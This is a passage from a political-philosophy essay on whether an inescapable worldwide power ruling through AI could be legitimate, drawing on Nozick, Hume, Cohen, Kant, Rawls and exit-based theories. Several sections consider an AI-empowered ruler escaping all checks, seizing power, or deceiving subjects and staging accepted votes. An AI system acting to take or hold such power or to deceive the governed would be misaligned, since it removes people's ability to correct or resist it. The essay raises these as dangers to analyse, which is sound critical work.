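But AI services may become indispensable for a different reason than the goods in Klosko's examples. People have always needed protection from violence, but they would need an AI system to get a mortgage only if banks stopped approving mortgages any other way. A company that makes itself necessary by removing the alternatives shouldn't gain a claim to obedience, just as a man who buys every well in a district doesn't gain one by supplying the water.

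If AI systems did most of the farming and policing, Ruth's neighbours would contribute less, and she would owe them less in return. They would still restrain themselves by obeying the law, so she should stop at red lights as they do. Fairness could therefore give her a duty to follow useful rules along with everyone else, but it wouldn't show that the people or systems that made the rules had any special right to make them.

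### The subscriber who can switch

Chung and Schiff, who study AI policy at Purdue University, write that merely living in a place or using a digital service is "insufficient as a moral basis for binding authority". They draw on Locke's account of tacit consent, in which people could withdraw their consent by leaving. People who can't take part in society without automated tax filing, digital identity checks and welfare algorithms have lost that freedom.

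This reasoning applies to the claimant and, to some extent, the employee, but not to the subscriber. She read the terms and could switch to another company's chatbot within ten minutes. If the lack of a way out were the only problem with treating use as consent, she would have consented to be ruled through the service.

The subscriber has consented to the terms of the service. Chung and Schiff's statement would be too broad if it covered a provider's authority over its own service, but they are writing about public governance and probably don't mean it to. They say use is insufficient "especially" when people have little choice, so they seem to think it is insufficient in other cases too. They are right about the subscriber if the question is authority over the rest of her life, though lack of exit can't be the reason. She agreed only to use a chatbot, and nobody asked her about anything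 else.

Suppose a company did ask. It offers to manage a woman's money, diet and working day. Its AI system will make the decisions and she will follow them, but she can cancel whenever she likes. She thinks about it for a week and signs. It would be hard to deny that she has given the company some authority over her life, much as people do when they hire a strict coach. She might be unwise, but she knew what the company was proposing and could have declined.

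Being able to cancel matters here in a way it didn't for the chatbot. As long as she can end the arrangement, continuing with it is some sign that she still agrees. If the company later bought all its rivals and abolished cancellation, her earlier free choice wouldn't count as consent to the new arrangement, because she had agreed only to one she could end. Her signature also wouldn't bind her husband, who thought the arrangement was ridiculous.

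For systems that people can't avoid, Chung and Schiff propose safeguards that come as close as possible to the conditions for consent. Some would restore a real choice by keeping practical alternatives to AI in credit scoring, hiring and identity checks. Someone who could use a paper form but preferred the AI system would have agreed to use it. Other safeguards would give people a say. For example, before a tax authority changed its algorithmic rules, citizens would have time to examine and challenge them.

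A review period like this could help people in the claimant's position a good deal, probably more than any consent form. But a taxpayer who challenges a new rule and loses still has to pay. If the authority is entitled to his money, that must be because the rule is fair or was fairly made, not because he agreed to it.

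## Is it enough to choose among communities or providers under one power?

If Ruth can switch chatbots within ten minutes, she has some protection from the company that runs hers. A worldwide power could give her the same kind of choice about almost everything else. She might choose her town from thousands with different laws, and her bank, school and AI assistant from dozens of competitors, and move for free whenever she changed her mind. No such power exists as of December 2026, but several writers have designed societies rather like this, usually as something to hope for.

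Ruth could then leave any *unit* (a community or provider) but not the *system* (the power over all of them). Suppose the passengers on Hume's ship can choose among a hundred cabins, each with its own rules about noise, smoking and prayer. A man who moves from a strict cabin to a lax one has chosen the lax rules and may well have consented to them, but he hasn't chosen the captain. A defender of the arrangement might answer that a man with a hundred cabins to choose from hardly needs a way off the ship.

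### Communities that people can leave

Nozick ends *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* with a thought experiment in which anyone can create an inhabited world by imagining it. The inhabitants can also imagine worlds of their own and move to them. Nozick calls a world that everyone may leave an "association", and one that some people may not leave as they wish an "east-berlin". A monarch could not exploit the other members of an association, because they would all move to a world exactly like it but without him. Worlds also compete for useful members, so each person receives roughly what they contribute.

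In Nozick's thought experiment, people imagine worlds to live in, but he has to forbid them to imagine inhabitants designed to want nothing more than to live in the world made for them. Such inhabitants would stay even as "abject slaves". Nozick can set that rule for a thought experiment, but it would not bind real rulers who could shape their subjects' wants.

Nozick calls the real-world counterpart the framework. It is a society of many communities that people may join if the members admit them and leave when they like. Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) quotes his view that these communities need not be libertarian, so one might abolish private property and another might require daily prayer. Nozick admits that in reality moving costs money, there may be too few like-minded people to fill the community someone wants, and some communities will try to keep their members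 ignorant of other communities.

More importantly for Ruth, people in the thought experiment who leave a world also leave whoever rules it, while people in the framework who leave a community remain under the framework. The argument about the monarch therefore applies to a bad mayor but not to whoever runs the framework, because people can't all move to a second Earth that lacks only him. Suppose Ruth's work is worth 100 a year to any town. If one town offers her 70, another will offer 80, and competition will push the offers up towards 100. But if the central power takes 30 from everybody, wherever they live, she is left with 70 and can't get more by moving.

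The philosopher Ralf Bader points out in *The framework for utopia* that if people are forced to stay in a community, or if moving would cost them anything, their staying doesn't show that they think it is the best one. But even if Ruth could move for free, her staying would show only that she preferred her town to the others, because every town would come with the same framework.

In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas argues that people must be free to form associations and to leave them, but that a community may otherwise treat its members as harshly as they will put up with. He accepts that leaving may mean giving up a great deal, but thinks a person can still be free to leave as long as a wider society will take her in. The philosopher Susan Moller Okin objected to theories that rely on exit in this way because the people with the most reason to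 leave are often the least able to. In some communities, for example, girls get little schooling and marry early.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander tried to deal with that problem in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, a 2014 essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. In the essay, a wizard reveals an unsettled archipelago and gives a free ship to any group large enough to found a colony. Conservative Christians, free-market capitalists and people trying to avoid doughnuts all settle under their own rules, and a central government called UniGov keeps the peace. A UniGov representative teaches every child a class about the other communities, and anyone who wants to leave can get a free ticket at a UniGov embassy. If a community tries to stop someone from leaving, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field".

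### Land outside every community

Nozick and Alexander give people other communities to join, while Beran wanted to give them a place that belonged to no state. In *The Consent Theory of Political Obligation* (1987), he argued that a state resting on consent should let people emigrate, let regions secede and set aside a territory for dissenters. That territory would answer Simmons's objection, which Puryear quotes, that people today have no alternative to living in a state.

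The territory offered to dissenters would have to be good enough to live in, since turning down a strip of Antarctica would not show consent. The state would also have to give up its claim to it permanently, or the dissenters would be like Hume's settlers, whose prince still treated them as his subjects.

Otsuka (2006), in *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian*, proposes that each person be entitled to a plot of land. Anyone who refuses every government could acquire land outside any government's jurisdiction, declare it a one-person state and live by her own laws. If no ungoverned land remained, she would have a right to secede with land from an existing state. An equal share of the world's land, including the Sahara and Antarctica, is less than two hectares per person.

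Otsuka admits that for many people no amount of property would make life alone nearly as good as life in a society. He therefore adds that people must have a wide range of societies to choose from, urban and rural, with different politics and cultures, and that they must have enough wealth to move between them and flourish. Someone who stayed could then hardly be doing so out of mere resignation. He recommends a confederation of small, self-governing cities, towns and regions. Some might be strict and hierarchical, and he thinks their members' free and equal consent could make even those legitimate.

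This is the most demanding of the designs, and it comes closest to making residence count as consent. But a person who stays in one of Otsuka's towns consents only to that town's government, not to the body above the towns that settles their disputes.

Sovereign plots are a more radical option than the towns, because a woman who could declare her garden sovereign could leave the system without moving. If a worldwide power respected such declarations, people could leave it, though Ruth would still need its roads to fetch flour.

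| Design | Where a person can go | What this requires | What she still can't leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's framework | Any community that admits her | Affordable moves and honest information | The central authority |
| Kukathas's free association | Out of any community | A wider society that will take her in | Whatever power governs the wider society |
| Alexander's Archipelago | Another community, or a new one | Unsettled land and a well-behaved UniGov | UniGov |
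| Beran's territory | Land that belongs to no state | Good land that the state really gives up | Nothing, if the state keeps its word |
| Otsuka's plots and towns | Her own land, or one of many societies | Fairly equal wealth and great variety | The body that settles disputes between societies |

### The power that keeps the doors open

A right to leave is worth little if a community can stop people from leaving, so someone has to be able to enforce it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, a central authority does this, stops communities from invading each other and settles the disputes they can't settle peacefully. UniGov does all this and also limits pollution, stops communities from broadcasting to others that don't want to listen, and collects taxes.

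Such a guarantor can protect people's freedom to leave their communities only if the communities can't opt out of it. If the Christian community in Alexander's essay could withdraw from UniGov, a daughter who wanted to leave would lose the embassy that could help her do so.

This doesn't quite show that individuals couldn't leave. UniGov could let any adult move to a territory like Beran's without weakening its protection of those who stayed. But people in the territory would have nobody to turn to for help if a local strongman stopped them from leaving, and their children would be born there without choosing it.

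One could try to do without a guarantor. The blogger Curtis Yarvin, writing as Mencius Moldbug, proposed replacing today's governments with a "Patchwork" of tens or even hundreds of thousands of independent mini-countries. A company would run each one without regard to the residents' opinions, and residents who disliked it should move. The anarchist writer Kevin Carson describes this as the freedom to choose which "techno-feudal lord" to be ruled by. Even that choice is insecure, because only other companies could stop a company from keeping its residents in, and they might prefer to return its runaways in exchange for getting back their own.

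Kukathas sees the same dilemma for libertarians generally. They could have a union whose common power makes every community respect its members' liberty, or a federation that leaves communities alone, even those that oppress people. The common power might become an oppressor, but without it the oppressed have no one to turn to. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, Kukathas denies Nozick's claim that the framework is equivalent to a minimal state.

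### Does a limited guarantor need consent?

unifixion's *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* describes UniGov as a body with a very narrow mandate to make every society respect the right to leave. Perhaps a guarantor with only one job hardly needs anyone's consent. This idea has some merit, since if Ruth's neighbours lock her in a cellar, anyone may break down the door without asking the neighbours first.

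Nozick argues for the minimal state in a similar way. People without a government would hire agencies to protect their rights. *Minimal State* explains that each person would want an agency likely to win its disputes, so the strongest would attract more and more customers until it dominated the territory. It would stop outsiders from enforcing their own rights by methods it considered unreliable, and would compensate them by protecting them too. A state could thus arise without everyone's consent and, Nozick thinks, without violating anyone's rights.

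The philosopher Jared Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick's argument fails at every step, largely because it relies, without saying so, on a restricted conception of natural rights. But even if Nozick is right, his argument covers only part of what a guarantor of exit has to do. Nozick lists some of the difficulties. A man may want to leave after his community has paid for his training on the understanding that he would work there. He may be abandoning a family or escaping punishment. Someone has to decide whether he can go and what he can take with him, and the losing side has to accept the decision.

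Alexander's essay shows how quickly UniGov's job grows. A girl can't use her right to leave unless she knows about the other communities, so UniGov has to teach her about them. Her parents may have frightened her out of going, so UniGov needs laws on child-rearing. Families may move to a town with excellent schools and leave before the taxes fall due, so UniGov adjusts their taxes afterwards. Each addition is reasonable, but together they amount to a government with its own schools, courts, army and revenue. Anyone may rescue Ruth from the cellar, but that doesn't entitle them to inspect all the local schools and tax the neighbours.

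Something similar happens on the internet, where people can leave a forum much more easily than a town. Grimmelmann (2025), in *Cyber-Libertarian Exit*, observes that online communities above a moderate size tend to converge on having a bureaucracy to moderate posts.

The reply therefore works only for a small part of the guarantor's job, which is freeing people whom others hold by force, because that needs no consent from the captors. Taxing, judging and teaching everyone in the world needs further justification. It might come from how well or fairly the guarantor does these things, but it can't come from people's choice among towns.

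### Who could limit it?

Nozick leaves aside how to control a central authority "powerful enough to perform its appropriate functions", saying he has nothing special to add to what others have written about federations, checks and balances and the division of power. That was a fair omission in 1974, but those checks work only if other bodies can resist a central authority that ignores them.

Suppose 100 communities each have a strength of 1 and the guarantor has a strength of 10. It can stop any community from attacking another and can defeat an alliance of up to nine, but it would lose to an alliance of twenty. Now suppose its AI systems raise its strength to 1,000. It still performs the same duties under the same charter, but all 100 communities together could no longer make it keep to the charter.

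Guaranteeing the right to leave would also give UniGov reason to use its AI widely. It is supposed to punish even the slightest coercion against someone who wants to leave. Much of that coercion would happen at home, between parents and children, so UniGov would have to watch every household to do the job conscientiously.

Designers could divide the guarantor's power. For example, its police robots might act only when a court and two-thirds of the communities had each released a separate key, and the communities could use their own AI systems to check the guarantor for hidden instructions. These measures would help as long as the guarantor couldn't replace the robots or bypass the keys. Someone would still have to be strong enough to intervene if it tried to do either.

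The political theorist Robert Taylor's *Exit Left* belongs to the republican tradition, which treats arbitrary power as a central political evil. Taylor takes his account of such power from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who thinks that one agent dominates another if it has "the capacity to interfere with impunity and at will" in the other's choices. A master therefore dominates his slave even if he never interferes. By this standard, a guarantor with overwhelming AI that no one could control would dominate Ruth even while it kept to its narrow mandate.

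Taylor thinks exit is one of the best protections against domination. He would rather have governments help people leave, with relocation vouchers or a basic income, than send inspectors into workplaces, because inspectors acquire arbitrary power of their own. He also observes that leaving a city or province is much easier than leaving a country, so exit can restrain local governments more than national ones.

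This is a good argument for the free removal vans. A mayor who could lose half the town in a month would have much less arbitrary power over Ruth. But even where moving is easy, it may discipline governments less than Taylor hopes. Slate Star Codex noted in 2014 that Americans can move among fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, yet few do so for political reasons, and the states don't seem to have become less ideological to attract newcomers.

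Taylor acknowledges that the state above the towns is itself a danger. Vouchers are funded by taxes, tax collectors need discretion, and the more a state can command, the more attractive it becomes to groups that want to capture it. He ends his introduction with Kant's warning that a world state would be a "soulless despotism", and recommends free trade and migration between countries instead, partly so that victims of tyranny have a refuge. In his theory, then, being able to move between towns doesn't replace having other countries to go to.

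Taylor also responds to a 2011 article by the political theorist Mark Warren, who doubts that moving can reduce domination by the state and puts more trust in people's freedom to quit parties and other organisations. Taylor argues that parties dominate people mainly through the state, so switching parties gives only limited protection, especially if the parties collude. Ruth's freedom to leave her union would protect her from its leaders, but if every party in a world assembly supported the guarantor, switching parties would leave her just as subject to the guarantor's power.

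### Ten people and one key

Suppose the worldwide power sets aside a pleasant island as a refuge, promises never to govern it, and offers 10,000 places there to anyone who asks. Four thousand people have moved there. The rulers tell Ruth that she consents by staying, because she could go tomorrow.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen described a similar case in "The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom" (1983). Ten people are in a locked room with a single key. Any of them could, with effort, use it to open the door, but the door would let out only one person and then close for good. Nobody tries to leave, so each person is free to do so without the others getting in the way. But they aren't all free to leave, because once one goes, the other nine are stuck. Cohen called this collective unfreedom. He used it to answer people who said that nobody forces workers to work for an employer because any of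 them could save up and open a shop. He thought that might be true of each worker, but that there is room for only so many shops.

The rulers' claim has some merit if they make it about Ruth alone. She has somewhere decent to go, knows about it, and has decided to stay. If her sister can't come too, her decision may be less free than it looks, but the same is true of many ordinary moves.

The offer of a place on the island can't show that everyone who stays consents, because the island has room for only about one person in 800,000. If a million people wanted to go, 6,000 would get the remaining places, and the other 994,000 would be staying only because the island was full. Staying is therefore evidence of consent only while hardly anyone wants to leave. The offer also gives people almost no influence, because the rulers can never lose more than 10,000 subjects, however badly they rule.

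Cohen didn't think collective unfreedom always matters. If a hotel's coach trip has forty seats and only thirty of its hundred guests want to go, nobody has reason to complain. A small refuge could be just as adequate if very few people wanted it and the rulers had to enlarge it whenever it filled up. That obligation would then matter more than the number of free places.

The same limit applies to choosing among towns. Nozick's communities may turn people away, so someone whom none of them will accept has the right to leave but nowhere to go. Alexander avoids this by having UniGov's capital accept everyone. But then anyone rejected by every other community has to live directly under the one government they can't leave.

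### Changing AI providers

Stanger applies a similar idea to AI. She wants people to be able to take their accumulated context to a rival company, and she also wants a federation of small AI systems under local control. She calls each one a Kami, a term she takes from Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and the Oxford researcher Caroline Emmer de Albuquerque Green. A county historical society, for example, might keep a Kami that draws on a century of deeds, newspapers and recorded memories. A resident could ask it about her grandmother's farm, see which box and folder each answer came from, and correct a misdated photograph. The Kami would have limited computing power and shut down after three years unless the society's board voted to renew it. Stanger estimates that 100 to 150 libraries and similar institutions could start such a federation for $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three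 years.

Being able to move would give people real bargaining power. Suppose two assistants are equally good, but a user who switches would lose accumulated context worth $60 to her. Her provider can charge her up to $60 more than its rival before she gains by leaving. If she can take the context with her, the provider can charge hardly anything extra. A local system would also make a town less dependent on any one distant company, and the vote on renewal would let the community refuse without anyone having to leave.

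Stanger concludes that "A person who can leave is a citizen". That is a fair complaint about companies that lock their customers in, her main subject, but it would be misleading about Ruth. When she applied for a travel permit, a better assistant might help her fill in the form, but the authority's own system would still decide whether she could travel. If the authority required every provider to report users who criticised it, each new provider would report her, even if she switched daily.

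One of Stanger's own proposals would need something like a guarantor. She wants people to prove who and where they are before using an AI system's most dangerous capabilities, such as help with making a pathogen. This is sensible, but the check is useless if people can avoid it by switching providers, so someone must decide for all providers which capabilities count as dangerous. A power that nobody could replace might add planning strikes to the list.

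She wants civil society, rather than AI companies or the universities they help fund, to found the federation so that it can make rules that bind the powerful. The United States has about 9,000 locally controlled public libraries that already share catalogues and lend to one another. Their independence depends on laws and budgets that a government could change. A federation of small systems with deliberately limited computing power might preserve a town's records well, but it could not stop a government with the best AI from closing the libraries.

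### Would space be a way out?

Settlements on other planets might restore the empty places that Locke took for granted. As of December 2026, the only people living off the Earth are small, rotating space station crews, who legally remain under the authority of states. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming the Moon or a planet as territory. But it also requires them to authorise and supervise what their private companies do in space, and lets them keep jurisdiction over the spacecraft they register and the people aboard. If one power ruled the Earth, it would register every spacecraft and so keep jurisdiction over the people who left on them.

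Distance could still weaken the ruling power's control. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so officials on Earth couldn't direct a settlement there from moment to moment. But they could send an AI system with the settlers to govern them. Until the settlement could make its own medicines and spare parts, officials could also threaten to stop sending them.

Few people could go, at least for a long time. If rockets carried 100,000 emigrants a year, they would take 80,000 years to move eight billion people, even if nobody had children in the meantime. As with the island, this limit would matter much less if only a few thousand people wanted to leave.

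The founders of a space colony that could feed, repair and defend itself would have left the system as completely as Locke's emigrants left theirs. But they might not be much freer there. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell has argued that space settlements would be especially prone to tyranny, because people can't walk away from whoever controls the oxygen. The founders would at least have chosen to come, but their children would be born there, and if they disliked the colony's government, they would need a spacecraft and another place willing to take them.

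## Would such rule be worse than that of existing states?

Ruth hasn't consented to her rulers, but most people in Portugal haven't consented to their government either. Simmons thinks the same is true of nearly every state. According to the teaching notes *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, he argues that a consent theory has to explain why most citizens of an ordinary state have a duty to obey it. He says the theory fails because people can consent only expressly or tacitly, and few have done either.

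Simmons concludes that existing states have no right to rule most of the people they govern, a position called philosophical anarchism. He doesn't conclude that people should ignore the law, since much of it forbids things that are wrong anyway. He also allows that a state may do enough good to be worth having, but this doesn't give it a right to rule any particular person, just as a well-run shop has no right to business from people who have never been inside.

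A person can leave any one state but not the system of states, because states claim nearly all the land where people can live. A woman who leaves Portugal will arrive in Spain or some other state. If one power replaced them all, which is still hypothetical as of December 2026, she would have one possible ruler instead of about two hundred, though she already had no option of living without a ruler.

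The American anthropologist Robert Carneiro suggested in 1970 that states depended on trapped people from the start. Villages in the Amazon basin often fought each other, but land was plentiful, so the losers could move away and plant new gardens. In the narrow valleys of coastal Peru, between desert, mountains and sea, defeated villagers had nowhere else to farm. They stayed and paid tribute, and over many generations the winners built chiefdoms, kingdoms and finally an empire. Hume also thought that nearly all governments began by force, and that fraud or violence usually tainted the few apparent cases of consent. Ruth's rulers could therefore say that they had only completed what the first states began, by making it impossible for anyone to leave.

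This objection succeeds against anyone who thinks that the Portuguese have consented by staying and only Ruth has not. But Carneiro's theory suggests that losing the exit still makes a difference. The Amazonian villages fought too, but the winners didn't come to rule the losers, because the losers could leave.

### What other countries do for people who never move

In *Of the Constitution of the Roman Empire in the Age of the Antonines*, a chapter of his *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776), the historian Edward Gibbon compared the Europe of his day with an empire that had hardly any neighbours. He argued that Europe's division into many independent states protected liberty. A modern tyrant would feel some restraint from the example of other rulers, the fear of criticism, the advice of allies and the threat of enemies. Anyone he persecuted could cross a border and find safety, a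 new career, the freedom to complain and "perhaps the means of revenge".

Gibbon wrote that under a Roman tyrant "the world became a safe and dreary prison for his enemies". A fugitive who managed to reach the frontier would find ocean, desert, hostile tribes whose language he didn't speak, or dependent kings who would hand him back to please the emperor. Cicero had already told the exiled Marcellus that he was equally within the conqueror's power wherever he went.

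The lives of Locke and Rousseau support Gibbon's account of Europe. Locke fled to the Dutch Republic in 1683. Two years later the English government asked the Dutch to hand him over, and he hid in Amsterdam under a false name. He went home in 1689 and published the *Second Treatise* that year. In 1762 the authorities in Paris and Geneva ordered Rousseau's arrest because of his books. He took refuge in Neuchâtel, which belonged to the king of Prussia, and Hume later brought him to England. People who had never left their home towns could read what these exiles wrote.

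Other countries also give people what Buchanan called virtual exit, the chance to see things done differently. If one government bans a medicine and its neighbour allows it, anyone can look up what happened to the patients. A worldwide power could try different policies in different towns, but it would also decide which results to publish.

Having many states also lets people start again. If one country's officials wrongly class a man as a fraud, he may still be able to open a shop in another. If every office in the world used the same AI records, he would be classed as a fraud everywhere.

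Having many governments also lowers the risk that all of them will be bad at once. Suppose that any government has a 30% chance of being a tyranny. If one government rules the world, there is a 30% chance that everybody lives under tyranny. If ten governments each rule a tenth of the population, the average person still has a 30% chance of living under tyranny, but the chance that all ten are tyrannies is about six in a million. There would almost always be a free country to shelter people and criticise the tyrants. Real governments copy and invade each other, so the true chance would be higher, but still well below 30%.

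### War and closed borders

Independent states also fight each other. The Second World War killed more than 50 million people, and a nuclear war could kill many more. A single power might prevent such wars, and this is the best reason for wanting one.

States also don't always take in people who need refuge. In 1939 the liner *St. Louis* carried 937 passengers, nearly all of them Jewish refugees, from Hamburg to Havana. Cuba admitted 28, the United States and Canada admitted none, and the ship went back to Europe. Britain took 288, all but one of whom survived the war. Of the 620 who went to France, Belgium and the Netherlands, 254 died in the Holocaust. A right to leave may be of little use when other countries refuse entry, and the survival of nearly everyone Britain took shows how much difference one country's willingness to admit people can make.

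In *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace* (1795), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant accepted that the existence of separate states is "itself a state of war", but he still preferred separate states to a universal monarchy. He thought that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a world monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. Such a collapse was plausible when an order took months to reach a distant province. AI systems could apply a new rule everywhere at once, so the despotism Kant feared might never collapse.

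Kant had another reason that AI doesn't weaken. He thought that even "a race of devils" could live under good laws if they were intelligent enough to design a constitution in which their selfish aims checked each other. Similarly, he expected lasting peace to come from a balance between lively rivals. He thought a despot could also produce peace, but only by weakening everyone else. Ruth's rulers would have no rival strong enough to check them.

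The political theorist Hannah Arendt went further in an essay on the philosopher Karl Jaspers. She thought politics depends on many peoples limiting one another, so a world government with a monopoly of force would be a tyranny and the end of political life as we know it. This seems too strong, since people in a world republic could still argue about taxes and schools, but she was right that they would have nobody outside the republic to appeal to.

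Arendt's *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) also gives the other side some support. Arendt, who had been stateless herself, described people who lost their citizenship between the wars and found that no country would protect their rights. Because states had divided the whole world among themselves, a person who lost a place in one could be left without a place in any. A worldwide state could solve this by making everyone a citizen. But Arendt also warned that a highly organised humanity might one day decide, by majority vote, that it would be better off without some of its members. Unlike the *St. Louis* passengers, some of whom Britain admitted, those people would have no other country to take them in.

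Which is worse therefore depends partly on how likely a catastrophic war is and whether anything less than a single power could prevent it. Kant hoped that a federation of free states could keep the peace. If it could, people would get most of the benefits of a single power and still have other countries to go to.

### Order without consent

Hume didn't think that governments needed consent, so it would not have troubled him much that Ruth never gave it. He divides moral duties into two kinds. People perform some by instinct, as when they love their children, pity the unfortunate and feel grateful to those who help them. Other duties, such as respecting property, keeping promises and obeying the government, go against people's inclinations, and people accept them only because they see what would happen otherwise.

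Hume says people should obey because "society could not otherwise subsist". Social contract theorists say people should obey because they must keep their word. Hume thinks the only good reason to keep one's word is that people couldn't live and trade together if nobody did. The same kind of reason supports obedience directly, so bringing in a promise adds nothing.

On this view, Ruth's rulers would have to keep the peace and protect the weak from the strong, but nobody would need to choose them. Hume even thinks that usurpers can become lawful rulers over time as people get used to them, and that holding power gives a ruler a strong claim to keep it because revolutions are so disorderly. He could therefore approve of a benevolent AI ruler that had seized power, if it governed well for long enough.

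Hume's remark that the Roman people were grateful to Augustus supports the same conclusion. Hume says they were unfortunate because no regular line of succession followed and armies fought over the throne. He does not blame their misfortune on never having chosen their emperors, which he thinks would have been impracticable. An AI ruler that never died might avoid wars of succession, unless people fought over who controlled it.

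But the gratitude may not show much about Augustus's right to rule. Gibbon thought that Augustus deliberately deceived people by keeping the senate and the forms of the old republic, because he saw that they would submit to slavery if he respectfully assured them that they were still free. An AI ruler could deceive people in the same way.

Gibbon also judged that humanity was happiest and most prosperous between the death of the emperor Domitian in 96 and the accession of Commodus in 180. The empire's rulers in those years had absolute power, and most of them governed well. So Ruth could be very happy under rulers she couldn't escape. But Gibbon added that this happiness "depended on the character of a single man". Commodus inherited the same powers and abused them, and his victims had nowhere to flee.

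Hume's argument also isn't enough to justify Ruth's rulers. It shows that people need some government, but Portugal already has one. To justify ruling the whole world, the rulers would have to show that separate states couldn't keep order, perhaps because one of them was about to start a war that would kill billions.

Hume allowed people to resist a government when obeying it would ruin the public, though he wanted them to do so only in desperate cases. The risk of resistance gave rulers of his time some reason to stop short of extremes. People under an all-powerful AI might have the same right to resist but no chance of succeeding.

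### Reasons that citizens could accept

John Rawls denied that a right to emigrate makes people's acceptance of their government free. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he compared the state with a church. Someone who stops believing can leave her church without the state punishing her, so she accepts the church's authority freely while she stays. To leave her country, she has to give up the society and culture she grew up in, and often the language in which she learned to think. Rawls therefore thought political power needed some other justification.

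John Rawls proposed that power is legitimate only when rulers exercise it under a constitution whose essential parts all reasonable citizens could be expected to endorse, even if they never actually agreed to it. The test is whether the constitution treats citizens as free and equal, so meeting it doesn't mean that they consent by staying.

Rawls developed his theory for an imaginary closed society that people enter only by birth and leave only by death. He meant this as a simplification, but it describes Ruth's world better than it describes any real country. His theory would therefore apply almost unchanged where no one can leave, but Locke's would not.

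Under AI-mediated rule, the test would require equal basic rights, including political ones, and public reasons for important decisions. If an AI system refused Ruth a travel permit, even correctly, she would have to be able to understand the kind of reason behind the refusal and challenge it if it didn't apply to her. A benevolent AI that allowed no elections would probably fail the test, however well it ran the hospitals.

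Rawls rejected world government in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), agreeing with Kant that it would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil strife. His test shows what such a government would owe its citizens but gives them no way to enforce it.

### When silence might mean something

Cíbik defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. This definition would suit a world without exit, because Ruth could dissent at home.

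In *Political Legitimacy of Democratic States*, Cíbik treats free and fair elections as only the first step towards legitimacy, and people's acceptance of the electoral system as the second. He argues in *Democratic legitimacy and social discontent* that a democracy without at least minimal public acceptance can lack legitimacy even if its elections are as good as possible. On his view, a worldwide democracy could therefore count every vote honestly and still lack legitimacy.

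Silence would count as consent only if dissent were safe from subtle penalties as well as prison. If people who criticised the authority waited three weeks longer for a permit, others would learn to say nothing. An outside observer could check for such penalties by following what happens to people who protest. If 5 people in 100 protest openly, and a year later they have the same jobs and get their permits as quickly as everyone else, the silence of the other 95 is some evidence that they accept the authority. If nobody ever protests, the observer should suspect that people are afraid to.

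Dissent would also have to be visible to other people, not just to the rulers. Otherwise, like the enemies of Hume's usurper, each objector might think she was alone. Ruth's world would need organisations outside the rulers' control that could count the objectors and publish the number.

Even then, some people would be silent because they were busy or thought that complaining was useless. It is also unclear how the proposal would apply to Ruth's neighbour. If he protests every Saturday, he plainly doesn't consent. The authority might be legitimate because most people accept it, but he would still have to live under it, whereas in a world of many states he could at least try to move.

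*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026) is also about public acceptance, but uses "legitimacy" in Weber's sense. Abiri points out that even a perfectly benevolent AI could lack such legitimacy, much as social media companies gave people new ways to speak and still faced anger about who had made them the judges of speech. Abiri recommends that institutions people already recognise should make the rules for AI, explain them in familiar terms and let people appeal to an impartial reviewer. These measures would make dissent more useful, though Simmons's objection to Weber still applies to any belief that rulers produce by deception.

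### Voting when the loser cannot leave

Ruth's rulers might hold elections and say that everyone who votes consents to the result. The philosopher Peter Singer argued along these lines that voting would make no sense if nobody accepted the outcome.

Ramelet (2020), in *Why Voting Does Not Imply Consenting*, replies that people vote for many reasons. In the 2017 French presidential election, many people voted for Emmanuel Macron only to stop Marine Le Pen. Some voters choose a party they don't support to send a message to the one they do. Others vote against a candidate who they think should never have been allowed to stand, and wouldn't accept that candidate's victory. Ramelet uses "consent" to mean inner acceptance, which Simmons would call approval, but these examples also count against treating a vote as an act of consent.

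Having no exit makes this worse. The American lawyer Lysander Spooner argued in *No Treason* (1870) that a man who will be ruled by others whatever he does may use the ballot to defend himself. Spooner compared such a voter to a man forced into battle, who doesn't agree to the war by shooting to save his own life. Ruth would be in this position at every election.

Losing an election matters more when people can't leave. Ramelet reports a study of several countries by Anderson and colleagues (2005), which found that people who had voted for the losing side thought less well of the authorities than the winners did, but mostly still trusted the system. That trust seems to last as long as they think they might win next time. A small minority that lost every worldwide election would have neither that hope nor another country to go to. It would need rights that the majority couldn't vote away,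 and perhaps control over its own schools and towns.

Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether AI can make it easier to accept losing a vote. They asked 181 people in the United States to vote on three proposals about work, including one to raise the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour. Some participants first talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Some saw a map of other people's predicted views and explored the profiles of at least three people who disagreed with each other, which included recordings of them explaining their experiences. The four groups, of 42 to 48 people each, had the interview, the map, both or neither.

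The researchers then had the decision go against every participant on every proposal, because people look hardest at whether a process is fair when they lose. They also chose the people on each participant's map so that the average opinion matched the result.

Participants who saw the map trusted the decisions more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and said they understood them better, by 0.77. They were also somewhat more willing to abide by them (0.34), though this result was less certain. They trusted the process more even though their opinions of the proposals hardly changed. The interview made people feel more heard, but among those interviewed, the map raised trust by only about 0.18, perhaps because they had put more into the process and minded losing more.

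This is encouraging if the vote is real, because hearing why other people disagree seems to make defeat easier to accept. But nobody in the experiment could have won, and some participants correctly suspected that the vote percentages weren't real. One of them heard their own recording and was reassured that the people on the map were genuine. They were, but the researchers had selected them to fit the result.

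Ruth's rulers could do the same thing on a much larger scale, so her trust in an election would be poor evidence that it was fair. The experiment also can't show how people react to losing when they have no way out, because the participants were volunteers who could close the browser whenever they liked, and the decisions had no effect on their wages.

### A ruler that people cannot check

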